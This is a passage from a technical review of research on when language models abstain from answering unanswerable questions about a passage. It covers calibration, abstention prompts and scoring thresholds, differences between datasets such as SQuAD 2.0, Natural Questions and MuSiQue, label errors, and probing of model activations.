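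For P(IK), the researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained it to predict the share of right answers. The training questions came without passages, but adding a passage still changed the prediction. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted chance of a right answer was 18%. It rose to 78% when an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

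A forecast of correctness such as P(IK) can take account of what a passage supports even if no prompt mentions answerability. Hints taken from a different maths problem lowered P(IK), but wrong hints for the right problem left it somewhat too high. Li and colleagues (2026) found that related but unhelpful text caused similar overconfidence. Calibration also failed to carry over to some other tasks. When asked to complete the last word of a story, a model trained only on trivia had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%.

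### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions, and this instruction tuning tends to harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates its effect from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. On MMLU, the average ECE of six models rose from 6.2 points to 19.3 after instruction tuning, and to 22.0 when the chat template was added. Even so, accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the tuning and a further 1.1 with the template.

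The researchers then showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked for its confidence. They put the answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's.

| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "its own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

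These are averages, and some individual differences were small. For Llama 3.1 70B, the extra ECE was only 2 to 2.5 points for the two forms of stated confidence and was not statistically significant.

The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are a reason to design an answerability check that asks for the verdict before the model answers, or that presents a finished answer as the user's. They tested the second approach, and it improved calibration without retraining. The first is an inference from their results, but it fits Pagadala and colleagues' finding that an unqualified earlier statement by the assistant made Gemma-4-31B much less likely to abstain.

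An older study, *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is more favorable to instruction tuning. It asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on questions that included invented names and false premises. Llama 2's chat versions used the scale with some success, while the untuned versions could hardly use it at all. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that newer untuned models were generally better calibrated than tuned ones, even when they had to state their confidence. Their evidence on this point is stronger because they computed ECE for matched pairs of models, whereas the 2023 comparison relied mainly on charts of confidence against accuracy and refusals. Liu and colleagues also found that answers almost never expressed doubt unless the prompt asked for it, so a well-calibrated score may be of little use to someone who reads only the answer.

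Prompt style also affects calibration, but no style is reliably best. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues, prompts with worked examples gave the best calibration most often, mainly when a separate small model estimated the confidence. Percentages stated by the model itself were best in the fewest comparisons. If an answerability prompt also adds examples or a request for reasoning, its own effect is harder to isolate, because those additions can change calibration by themselves.

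### Stating a threshold and a penalty

A prompt that only offers the option to abstain does not specify how confident the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests state this threshold. Their suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > *t* confident" and then gives the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points.

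The penalty makes the threshold the best policy. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its formula. If one wrong answer cancels out five right ones for someone, they should set the threshold at five sixths, or about 83%.

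The proposal is mainly about how to grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. Researchers can also vary the stated threshold *t* and check whether accuracy and errors change as they should, which the paper calls behavioural calibration. This check doesn't require asking the model for a percentage.

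The instruction for a passage-based test would need another sentence defining a correct answer as one that the passage supports. Without it, a model that is sure of an answer from memory could follow the instruction and still give an answer the passage doesn't support, because the threshold would apply to the probability that the answer is true rather than the probability that the passage supports it.

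Models do not necessarily follow a stated threshold, even after training on it. Wu and colleagues trained a model with varying thresholds in its prompts and found that its rate of wrong answers hardly depended on the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and traced it to the training method, which samples several replies to each question, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

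Suppose six of the eight replies in a group are right and two are wrong. A wrong reply loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Once the group's mean score is subtracted and the result is divided by the group's standard deviation, each right reply counts for +0.58 and each wrong one for −1.73 at both thresholds, so the model gets the same training signal. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and such groups were rare.

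He and colleagues removed the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, they also gradually scaled down the scores at high thresholds during training. This multiplies all three scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then abstained more often as the threshold rose from 10% to 90%. Averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, factual knowledge and science, its abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Both changes are in the right direction, but 81% is well below the 90% requested. On a single test with 81% accuracy at the 90% threshold, each answer would earn an average of 0.81 − 9 × 0.19 = −0.90 points, so the model would score better by never answering.

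One comparison model had standard training, which rewarded only correct answers. Its abstention rate and accuracy barely changed across thresholds. Stating the threshold in the prompt evidently had very little effect on a model of that size and training, although larger models with more varied training might respond better.

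## Comparisons across reading-comprehension datasets

The same kind of option prompt raised Flan-T5's overall accuracy by 51 points on Natural Questions but by only 22 on MuSiQue. Most of that difference arises because the test sets contain different shares of unanswerable questions. Researchers have proposed several causes for the remaining differences but have tested only a few.

### How researchers make a question unanswerable

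For SQuAD 2.0, people read a paragraph and wrote questions that it seems to answer but doesn't, using methods such as negation, antonyms and swapped names. For example, one paragraph describes how the Vikings' descendants in Normandy replaced the Norse religion with Catholicism, and the question is "What was replaced with the Norse religion?" The question takes nearly all its words from the paragraph but reverses which religion replaced the other.

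The questions in Natural Questions are real searches, so nobody wrote them to be tricky. Slobodkin and colleagues made the unanswerable ones by pairing questions with a similar paragraph that doesn't contain the answer. For example, the query "when did the nba add the three point line ?" comes with a paragraph about a soccer league that also used a three-point line.

A MuSiQue question becomes unanswerable when one fact in the chain needed to answer it is missing. One example is the question of who, as of 2018, is the minister of the state where the tourist site of Hampi is located. A model can learn from the paragraphs that Hampi is in Karnataka and that the state's government has 27 ministers, including a Chief Minister. It can therefore get almost to the end of the chain, but the paragraphs don't name any of the ministers.

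RepLiQA uses documents about invented people and places. In one of them, the Greenleaf Cafe organises "Saturday Morning Miles" as part of a town's fitness initiative. A question about the event's name is answerable, but a question about its price would be unanswerable if the document didn't give one.

The SQuAD question requires close reading of one sentence, the basketball query requires noticing that the paragraph is about another sport, and the Hampi question requires checking every link. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, warn that datasets use "unanswerable" to mean different things, so an average across them can be hard to interpret.

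### The share of unanswerable questions

In the 2023 test sets, unanswerable questions made up 50% of SQuAD 2.0 (5,945 of 11,873), 69% of Natural Questions (7,719 of 11,208) and 40% of MuSiQue (1,316 of 3,266). An option prompt mainly helps on unanswerable questions, so it will appear most effective on Natural Questions, which has the largest share of them.

The formula from the first section shows how large this effect is. It needs the rise in abstention recall (*g*) and the fall in accuracy on answerable questions (*l*), and the separate results for answerable questions in the appendix of Slobodkin and colleagues make it possible to estimate both. For Flan-T5 on Natural Questions, *g* is about 77.9 points and *l* is 9.2 points:

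0.69 × 77.9 − 0.31 × 9.2 ≈ 51 points

With the same *g* and *l* but an even split, the gain would be 0.5 × 77.9 − 0.5 × 9.2, or about 34 points. The table gives each model's gain in overall accuracy, first as measured and then as estimated for an even split.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 31 → 31 | 51 → 34 | 22 → 29 |
| Flan-UL2 | 28 → 28 | 49 → 36 | 20 → 26 |
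| OPT-IML | 23 → 23 | 45 → 29 | 10 → 14 |

For Flan-T5, the gap between Natural Questions and MuSiQue shrinks from about 29 points to between 5 and 6, so the mix explains about four fifths of it. For OPT-IML, the gap shrinks from about 35 points to 15, which leaves a real difference between the datasets.

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also distorts comparisons under a single prompt. With the plain prompt, Flan-T5 scored 22.5% on Natural Questions and 41.2% on MuSiQue, which makes Natural Questions look much harder. With an even split, the estimated scores are 34% and 35%. They are close because Flan-T5 answered almost every unanswerable question in both sets, and its accuracy on the answerable ones was nearly the same (65.5% and 66.1%).

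The classification F1 for "unanswerable" has the same weakness. Under the option prompt, OPT-IML scored 85.4 on SQuAD 2.0 and 85.3 on Natural Questions, although its estimated over-abstention was about 10% on the first and 25% on the second. Natural Questions has so few answerable questions that needless abstentions on them barely affect the score. With an even split of answerable and unanswerable questions, OPT-IML's F1 on Natural Questions would be about 80.

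Some differences between the datasets clearly don't come from their mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. On an even split, Flan-T5 with the option prompt would score about 87% on SQuAD 2.0, 69% on Natural Questions and 64% on MuSiQue. On Natural Questions it loses points mostly on answerable questions, where its exact match was only 56%. On MuSiQue it loses points on both kinds, with about 67% abstention recall and 61% exact match.

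The prompt's wording also differed, with "N/A" in the MuSiQue version and "unanswerable" in the others. The researchers' preliminary test of the wordings avoids both problems because it used even splits and tried every wording on every dataset. With the wording that mentions the passage, the three models scored 82–85% on SQuAD 2.0, 60.5–69% on Natural Questions and 46.5–59% on MuSiQue. SQuAD 2.0 was therefore easier for these models even with the same mix and wording.

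The prompt's effect on a given dataset also varies by model. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, which used even splits throughout, abstention recall rose most on Natural Questions for all three older models but least there for both newer ones. The newer models already abstained on about half of its unanswerable questions under the plain prompt, so they had less room to improve.

An even split between answerable and unanswerable questions can also exaggerate the benefit. In the part of RepLiQA that Zhang and colleagues used for evaluation, 260 of 1,280 questions (20%) were unanswerable. The option prompt raised Llama's recall on RepLiQA by 26.5 points with almost no over-abstention. If Llama's answers stayed equally accurate, this would raise overall accuracy by about 13 points on an even split, but only about 5 points with 20% unanswerable questions, as in RepLiQA.

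### How closely the passage resembles one with the answer

Models find it much harder to reject a passage on the question's subject than one on a different subject. Wen and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions fixed and changing the passage. Their prompt always let the model reply "Unanswerable" if it was not sure. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and are weak by current standards, but the comparison is still one of the best controlled available.

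The table gives abstention recall on the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions with the original passage, with no passage, and with a passage from a randomly chosen question.

| Model | Original passage | No passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 82.0% | 70.3% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.9% | 60.2% | 96.6% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 85.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9% | 21.3% | 84.2% |
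| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 66.9% | 99.8% |

Five of the six models abstained almost every time they were given a random passage. GPT-3.5 answered nearly half of these questions when the passage was about the right subject and fewer than one in a hundred when it wasn't. Search systems usually return text that is at least on the subject, so an evaluation that uses random passages would miss most of the hallucination that occurs in practice.

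Four models abstained less often when they were given no passage. Wen and colleagues suggest that the original passage confuses the model and that removing it makes an answer more likely. A simpler explanation is that the researchers also deleted the instruction to use the documents, since there were none, which left the models free to answer from memory. The effects of the new wording and the missing passage can't be separated, but together they lowered GPT-4o's recall by 17 points.

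Mistral's overall SQuAD score, which is based on word overlap, rose from 38.5 to 43.1 when the model got a random, wrong passage for every question. Its abstention recall rose by 59 points, while its score on answerable questions fell from about 52 to about 2, if the sample was evenly split. By the break-even formula, random passages raise the overall score whenever more than about 46% of questions are unanswerable, even though no user would want such a system.

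Rajpurkar and colleagues found in 2018 that unanswerable questions written by people were harder for the systems of the time than those made by automatic retrieval or fixed rules. Natural Questions was nevertheless harder than SQuAD 2.0 for the models of 2023, although its retrieved paragraphs should make it easier. Something other than the resemblance of the passage must therefore be lowering their scores on Natural Questions, and label quality, discussed below, is a good candidate.

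### Yes-or-no questions and inconclusive evidence

Wen and colleagues also used three scientific datasets. PubMedQA and BioASQ contain yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and QASPER contains several kinds of questions about computer science papers. The table gives abstention rates with the original passages, first on answerable questions and then on unanswerable ones. It omits BioASQ, which has no unanswerable questions.

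| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | PubMedQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45% / 82% | 37% / 35% | 3% / 31% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21% / 65% | 62% / 60% | 30% / 57% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 4% / 85% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% / 25% | 25% / 24% | 12% / 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% / 53% | 20% / 22% | 15% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 5% / 84% | 30% / 38% | 41% / 99% |

On PubMedQA, the models abstained about equally often on answerable and unanswerable questions, and only GPT-4o distinguished between them at all. The labels probably explain much of this. The researchers counted questions as unanswerable when PubMedQA's answer was "maybe", the third option besides "yes" and "no". But "maybe" means that a study's evidence was inconclusive, which a passage can state clearly. In one example, 62% of players believed that rugby headgear prevents concussion, while only 33% of coaches did. A model could reasonably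 answer "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the headgear works, and neither answer would be a hallucination in the usual sense.

QASPER's unanswerable questions come with an empty passage, so a model can identify them just by noticing that the text is missing. Mistral abstained on 85% of them, compared with 25% on SQuAD 2.0, but the higher rate is weak evidence of its ability to judge whether a real passage answers a question.

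Flan-T5 never abstained on yes-or-no questions when given the original passage or no passage. The researchers suspected that the cause was the instruction to "only answer 'Yes' or 'No'" to such questions, which came before the option to answer "Unanswerable". To test this, they removed the yes-or-no instruction and kept the option to abstain. The table gives the abstention rates on yes-or-no questions without a passage, before and after the change.

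| Model | PubMedQA | BioASQ | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 30% → 50% | 3% → 56% | 1% → 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | 90% → 83% | 11% → 54% | 28% → 9% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 0% → 84% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% → 48% | 36% → 29% | 98% → 43% |

An instruction about the form of the answer had suppressed much or all of Flan-T5's and Llama 2's abstention. GPT-3.5 got worse on all three datasets, possibly because the scoring checked only the first words of each reply and missed abstentions phrased as full sentences, though nobody tested this.

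The two biomedical datasets also suggest that the prompt's wording affects abstention. With random passages, all six models abstained on more than 90% of the answerable PubMedQA questions and on none of the BioASQ questions. The PubMedQA prompt listed "yes", "no" and "Unanswerable" as permitted replies, while the BioASQ prompt permitted only "yes" or "no" and mentioned "Unanswerable" in a separate sentence. Since six such different models all had a rate of exactly zero on BioASQ, the prompt or the scoring seems a more likely cause than a shared inability to abstain.

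The name of the abstaining reply also affected how often the models abstained. Replacing "unanswerable" with "maybe" lowered Vicuna's abstention rate on PubMedQA without a passage from 90% to 9%, but lowered GPT-3.5's only from 78% to 71%. An option prompt for yes-or-no questions should therefore list the abstaining reply alongside "yes" and "no" and give it a name that can't also be an answer.

### Chains of facts

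Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue is hard because its questions require several steps of reasoning and few training datasets contain such questions, let alone unanswerable ones. They note that the models also did worse on its answerable questions, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

Questions that require several steps may make answerability harder to judge, because a model that fails to connect two facts may conclude that the connection isn't there. This would explain why the option prompt made Llama abstain on so many answerable MuSiQue questions in the experiments by Lavi and colleagues. It would also explain why models answer unanswerable questions, since a model that doesn't check every link can miss the one that is absent. MuSiQue breaks each question into single steps, so researchers could test this idea by asking the steps one at a time with the same paragraphs.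 If abstention then became accurate, it would show that the difficulty lies in combining the steps.

However, more steps don't always make a missing answer harder to spot. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ (a set of questions nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems). Before a model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Insufficient".

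The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions best for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue (AUROC 0.913) and worst for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 (0.640). MuSiQue was evidently one of the easier datasets for the Qwen model, which averaged only about 0.80 over the three. The best and worst results alone don't show that MuSiQue is easier, because they come from different models.

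How a question is made unanswerable may matter more than how many reasoning steps it requires. Slobodkin and colleagues replaced the missing MuSiQue paragraph with a similar one, while Nguyen and colleagues say they removed a supporting document. A model can mistake a similar paragraph for the missing one, but it has nothing to mistake if the paragraph is only deleted. This could explain the different results, although the models also differ.

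HotpotQA, which also needs facts from several passages, fits this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used a version in which misleading passages replace the supporting ones. The models' first-word preference to answer or abstain was right 82–92% of the time, compared with 62–77% on average over the three main datasets. When all the supporting passages are gone, a model can reject the text at the first step. The hardest case is probably when most but not all of the needed facts are present. Li and colleagues' results support this, since they found overconfidence when models had two facts out of three.

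### Answers from memory

A model has less reason to abstain when the passage lacks an answer if it learned that answer in training. When Wen and colleagues removed the passages, GPT-4o abstained on only 40% of the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, compared with 97.5% of the answerable QASPER questions. SQuAD includes questions such as which pumps industrial boilers use, and a model may well have learned the answers. Many QASPER questions refer to "this study" or "the models" and can't be understood without the paper.

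Some models answered even these questions. In a sample of GPT-3.5's failures on QASPER, half involved words such as "they" with nothing to refer to, and about 30% were general questions such as "What is a soft label?" A model can only guess at what the first kind is asking about, but its answer to a general question may be correct and useful.

A model can also recall a related fact that doesn't answer the question. One unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question asks which lake contains part of the Rhine Falls. Without the passage, GPT-3.5 replied "Lake Constance", apparently because the Rhine flows out of that lake. About a fifth of the failures the researchers sampled for unanswerable SQuAD questions were on questions of this type, with a famous name and no correct answer. Half were on open-ended questions, such as what effect technologies and resources generate, to which almost any sentence could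 serve as a reply.

RepLiQA shows that models can give unsupported answers at a high rate without recalling memorized facts. Its documents are invented, yet Llama and Gemma answered more than half of its unanswerable questions even when Lavi and colleagues told them to check the passage first. A model may still use general knowledge to guess the price of an event at an invented café, but it can't be recalling the price. Telling models to rely only on the passage is therefore sensible but unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

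### Search queries and familiar formats

Slobodkin and colleagues propose two further reasons for the lower scores on Natural Questions: search queries often don't look like ordinary questions, and the models had trained mainly on datasets with ordinary questions, such as SQuAD. One query in their material is "a medical term which means a deficiency but not a total lack of oxygen?" Another is about who won the college football championship "tonight", which can't be answered from an encyclopedia paragraph without a date.

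Neither reason was tested. Rewriting the queries as complete questions and rerunning the same prompt would test the first. The existing scores suggest that odd phrasing is only part of the problem. Under the plain prompt, Flan-T5's answers to answerable queries had a word-overlap score of 80.0, so it understood most of them. Its exact match was only 65.5, and the gap between the two scores was more than twice as wide as on SQuAD 2.0. This means that many of the answers marked wrong were partly right but longer or shorter than the reference.

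The evidence for familiarity is somewhat better. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, Flan-T5 XL, the smallest of the six models, had the best overall score on SQuAD 2.0, at 87.4 against 82.6 for GPT-4o. It was excellent at abstaining on this type of question but never abstained on PubMedQA with the original passages. This contrast seems more likely in a model that had learned to write "unanswerable" in a particular format than in one with a general sense of what a passage supports.

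This is only a pattern in the results. To test it properly, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without SQuAD-style unanswerable questions and compare them on other datasets. Until someone does this, a high SQuAD 2.0 score for a model that may have trained on similar items is weak evidence of how it will behave on a company's own documents.

### Wrong labels

Some apparent hallucinations are correct answers to mislabelled questions. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors made by a classifier that judges answerability from a model's internal activations, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from Natural Questions. Each set was split evenly between questions labelled answerable and questions labelled unanswerable.

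| Reason for the error | SQuAD, answerable | SQuAD, unanswerable | Natural Questions, answerable | Natural Questions, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 14 | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| Label wrong | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Answer present but not clearly tied to the question | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Unclear grammar | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Article title needed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label was wrong in 26 cases, 8 from SQuAD 2.0 and 18 from Natural Questions. One of these questions, about where in the body the ileum is, is labeled "unanswerable", although according to the passage the ileum is the third and final part of the small intestine. Another item is labeled correctly, but its question refers to a "MAC agent" while the passage mentions an MCA agent. A helpful assistant would treat that as a typo and answer.

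The 26% rate of wrong labels comes from a sample that contains only errors. A wrong label makes even a correct judgement count as an error, so wrong labels are bound to be more common in this sample than in the datasets as a whole.

On Natural Questions, the classifier for Llama misjudged 20% of the questions labelled unanswerable. If 11 in 25 of those errors come from wrong labels, then roughly 9% of the questions labelled unanswerable are mislabelled and counted as errors. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The total share of wrong labels would be higher, because this estimate leaves out mislabelled questions on which the classifier agreed with the label.

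The same calculation for SQuAD 2.0 gives about 2%, but Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7% when they checked directly. The estimate from errors is therefore probably too low, although it is based on only three wrong labels.

Some of the Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable can probably be answered. Annotators marked one paragraph as the answer to each query, but other paragraphs of the same article may answer it too. To make the questions harder, the researchers used a program to pick the unmarked paragraph closest in meaning to the query, which is where a second answer is most likely to be.

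Wrong labels limit the score a prompt can get. If 9% of the "unanswerable" questions have an answer in the passage, a perfect reader would reach an abstention recall of only 91%. Labels also affect measured over-abstention. In 9 of the 25 misjudged answerable items from Natural Questions, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly connect it to the question. One question is about the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives, but the passage only lists five officers who receive special office suites. A model could defensibly abstain there, so some of the over-abstention the prompt causes on Natural Questions may be reasonable.

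### Questions that reveal their own label

A system can sometimes guess a dataset's labels without reading, even when the labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features of the text and tested them on new documents. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions. Random guessing gives 50%.

On RepLiQA, a classifier given only the number of words in the question and in the document reached 95.3%. One given the words of the question but no document reached 90.5%, with an AUROC of 0.982. On SQuAD 2.0, the same kinds of classifier scored between 50.6% and 54.3%. The unanswerable questions in RepLiQA evidently differ in length and vocabulary from the answerable ones.

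On RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, word counts gave a better Brier score (0.050) than the researchers' activation-based classifiers (0.098 for Qwen and 0.138 for Gemma). This is a serious problem for any method that learns from the dataset's labels. A good result from a trained classifier on RepLiQA doesn't show that the model compared the question with the document.

Prompting is less exposed to the problem because a model that gets only an instruction and one question hasn't seen the labels, so it can't learn from them that questions of a certain length tend to be unanswerable. The low recall of Llama and Gemma on RepLiQA suggests that they didn't exploit this pattern. Worked examples in the prompt or training on the dataset could reveal some of the pattern.

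Part of SQuAD's advantage here comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose their test questions. They took one answerable and one unanswerable question from each paragraph, so the paragraph's length and subject couldn't be used to predict the label. For RepLiQA they kept all five questions about each document, and in 100 of the 256 test documents all five had the same label. Pairing RepLiQA's questions in the same way would remove the clues in the document, but removing the clues in the questions' wording would require new questions.

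## Evidence from inside the models

An option prompt can raise abstention by making a model better at recognising unanswerable questions or just by moving its threshold for abstaining. Evidence from inside the models mostly supports the second explanation, but only one study cited here, from 2023, compared a model's internal state with and without the prompt.

The models' replies offer a rough first check. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells a signal from noise. Applied to abstention, they are

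sensitivity = z(abstention recall) − z(over-abstention)

criterion = −½ × [z(abstention recall) + z(over-abstention)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures discrimination, and the criterion measures how reluctant the model is to abstain. The table applies these formulas to the estimated abstention rates of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 under the plain prompt and the option prompt. It leaves out three comparisons in which over-abstention was too close to zero for a stable estimate.

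| Model and dataset | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SQuAD 2.0 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 1.4 → 0.8 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 1.4 → 1.5 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3, MuSiQue | 1.5 → 1.3 | 0.2 → −0.6 |
| Gemma 3, Natural Questions | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0.7 → 0.1 |
| Gemma 3, MuSiQue | 1.5 → 1.6 | 0.8 → −0.1 |

The criterion fell every time, while sensitivity barely changed. The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, so the exact values are not very reliable, but the pattern is what we would expect if the prompt mainly made the models more willing to abstain.

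Work on other tasks gives similar results. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without passages, fell from 72% to 35% when a neutral prompt replaced a cautionary one. Under both prompts, and in all eight test conditions, models abstained more often where their answer was wrong than where it was right. In models that answer questions about images, *Dr. No* (2026) found that an abstention prompt acted as a coarse global control, and accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply on one benchmark. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that merely naming the abstaining reply can raise abstention, so abstention rates alone don't show why a model abstained more.

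### Training a probe

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word, and passes them to the next layer. Training a probe to predict a label from those numbers leaves the model itself unchanged. Slobodkin and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the form

P(unanswerable) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each number a weight, *b* is a constant and σ, as before, keeps the result between 0 and 1. For each model and dataset, they ran 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions through the model and recorded the last layer's activations at the first generated word. They fitted *w* and *b* to the labels, tested the probe on the full test set, and then repeated everything with the option prompt.

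The table gives the probes' F1 scores for the "unanswerable" class, without and with the option in the prompt. The last row gives the score for labeling every question unanswerable, which depends only on the share of questions that are unanswerable.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 89.9 → 89.4 | 86.1 → 86.2 | 77.5 → 77.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | 90.4 → 89.9 | 87.3 → 87.9 | 78.3 → 78.3 |
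| OPT-IML | 82.8 → 83.9 | 85.5 → 86.2 | 75.5 → 84.9 |
| Always "unanswerable" | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The option prompt changed the probe's score by about a point or less in eight of the nine cases, while the F1 of Flan-T5's replies on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 37.3 to 91.5. Most of the information reflected in those replies was therefore already present under the plain prompt, when the model was answering more than three quarters of the unanswerable questions.

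The exception is OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the probe gained 9.4 points, so the prompt may have improved recognition itself. OPT-IML's replies still reached only 54.1 on that dataset, so much of the information the probe could read went unused.

The F1 scores for Natural Questions are inflated because most of its test questions are unanswerable. If a probe is equally accurate on answerable and unanswerable questions, an F1 of 86.1 on Natural Questions means it classifies about 82% of questions correctly, close to the 81% implied by an F1 of 77.5 on MuSiQue.

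Slobodkin and colleagues also compressed the activations into three dimensions to plot them. Unanswerable questions that a model had wrongly answered lay between the answerable questions and the ones on which it had abstained. This fits a graded internal signal with a badly placed cut-off. But the groups were further apart with the option prompt, which suggests that the prompt changed the activations somewhat, even if it didn't make the labels much easier to predict.

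### Abstentions among the runner-up replies

A model usually writes a single reply, one word at a time. Beam search instead keeps several candidate replies and returns the most probable one at the end. If any reply in the final set was an abstention, Slobodkin and colleagues returned that one instead. They call this rule beam relaxation.

Widening the search from one reply to seven produced at least one abstention for more of the unanswerable questions, but barely changed the most probable reply. With three replies, the rule raised Flan-UL2's F1 for "unanswerable" on SQuAD 2.0 from 50.1 to 65.4. So an abstention was often among the more likely replies, even when nothing in the prompt had suggested one.

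A wide enough search would find an abstention for any question, so the effect on answerable questions matters. Using the runner-up replies lowered exact match on these questions by less than a point in some cases and by nearly 8 points in the worst cases, which used OPT-IML and seven replies. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Flan-UL2's F1 gain from 50.1 to 65.4 should have raised its overall exact match by 7 or 8 points, but the paper reports a rise from 60.2 to 60.9.

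### Erasing the signal

Activations could contain information about answerability that the model never uses. Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether Flan-UL2 uses this information by erasing it. They computed the smallest change to the activations that left no linear classifier able to predict answerability, and applied it to the model's last layer as it began its reply to each SQuAD 2.0 question.

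Flan-UL2 abstained less after the erasure. Its F1 for "unanswerable" fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and the exact-match scores imply that abstention recall fell from about 33% to 18%. The erased information, or something closely linked to it, evidently affected the replies.

The erasure also lowered exact match on answerable questions from 87.1 to 82.0, so it did some general damage to the model's performance. Erasing an unrelated direction for comparison would have helped to separate this damage from the effect of removing that particular direction, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The experiment covered one model and one dataset and used only the plain prompt, so it isn't evidence that an option prompt works through the same signal.

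### A direction for unanswerability

One can think of a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as unanswerability as a direction in that space. Lavi and colleagues looked for a direction for unanswerability in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, always using the option prompt.

1. At each layer, and at several positions just before the reply, they computed a candidate direction:

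   *v* = average activations for unanswerable questions − average activations for answerable questions

2. They added each candidate to the model's activations on separate validation questions and measured how much likelier the model became to begin its reply with "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". The measure was the average of log[P("un") ÷ (1 − P("un"))], and they kept the candidate with the highest value.

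3. They scaled the chosen direction to length 1, written *v̂*, and gave every new question the score

   score = *h* · *v̂*

   which measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

4. They classified a question as unanswerable if its score exceeded a threshold chosen on the validation questions.

The best directions came from near the middle of both models. On the dataset used to find them, they detected 84% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma, compared with averages of about 63% and 65% for the models' replies under the option prompt. An ordinary probe did slightly better than the directions, at 87% and 86%. But on datasets the probe wasn't trained on, its recall dropped by an average of 30%, compared with 7% for the direction.

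Much of the difficulty in applying a direction to a new dataset came from the threshold. The table shows four transfers for Llama, first with the original threshold and then with one reset using labelled questions from the new dataset.

| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable, classified correctly | Answerable, classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% → 76.7% | 16.4% → 77.2% |
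| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% → 78.1% | 99.6% → 87.0% |
| RepLiQA | SQuAD 2.0 | 72.5% → 81.5% | 90.1% → 81.3% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% → 95.8% | 28.2% → 29.3% |

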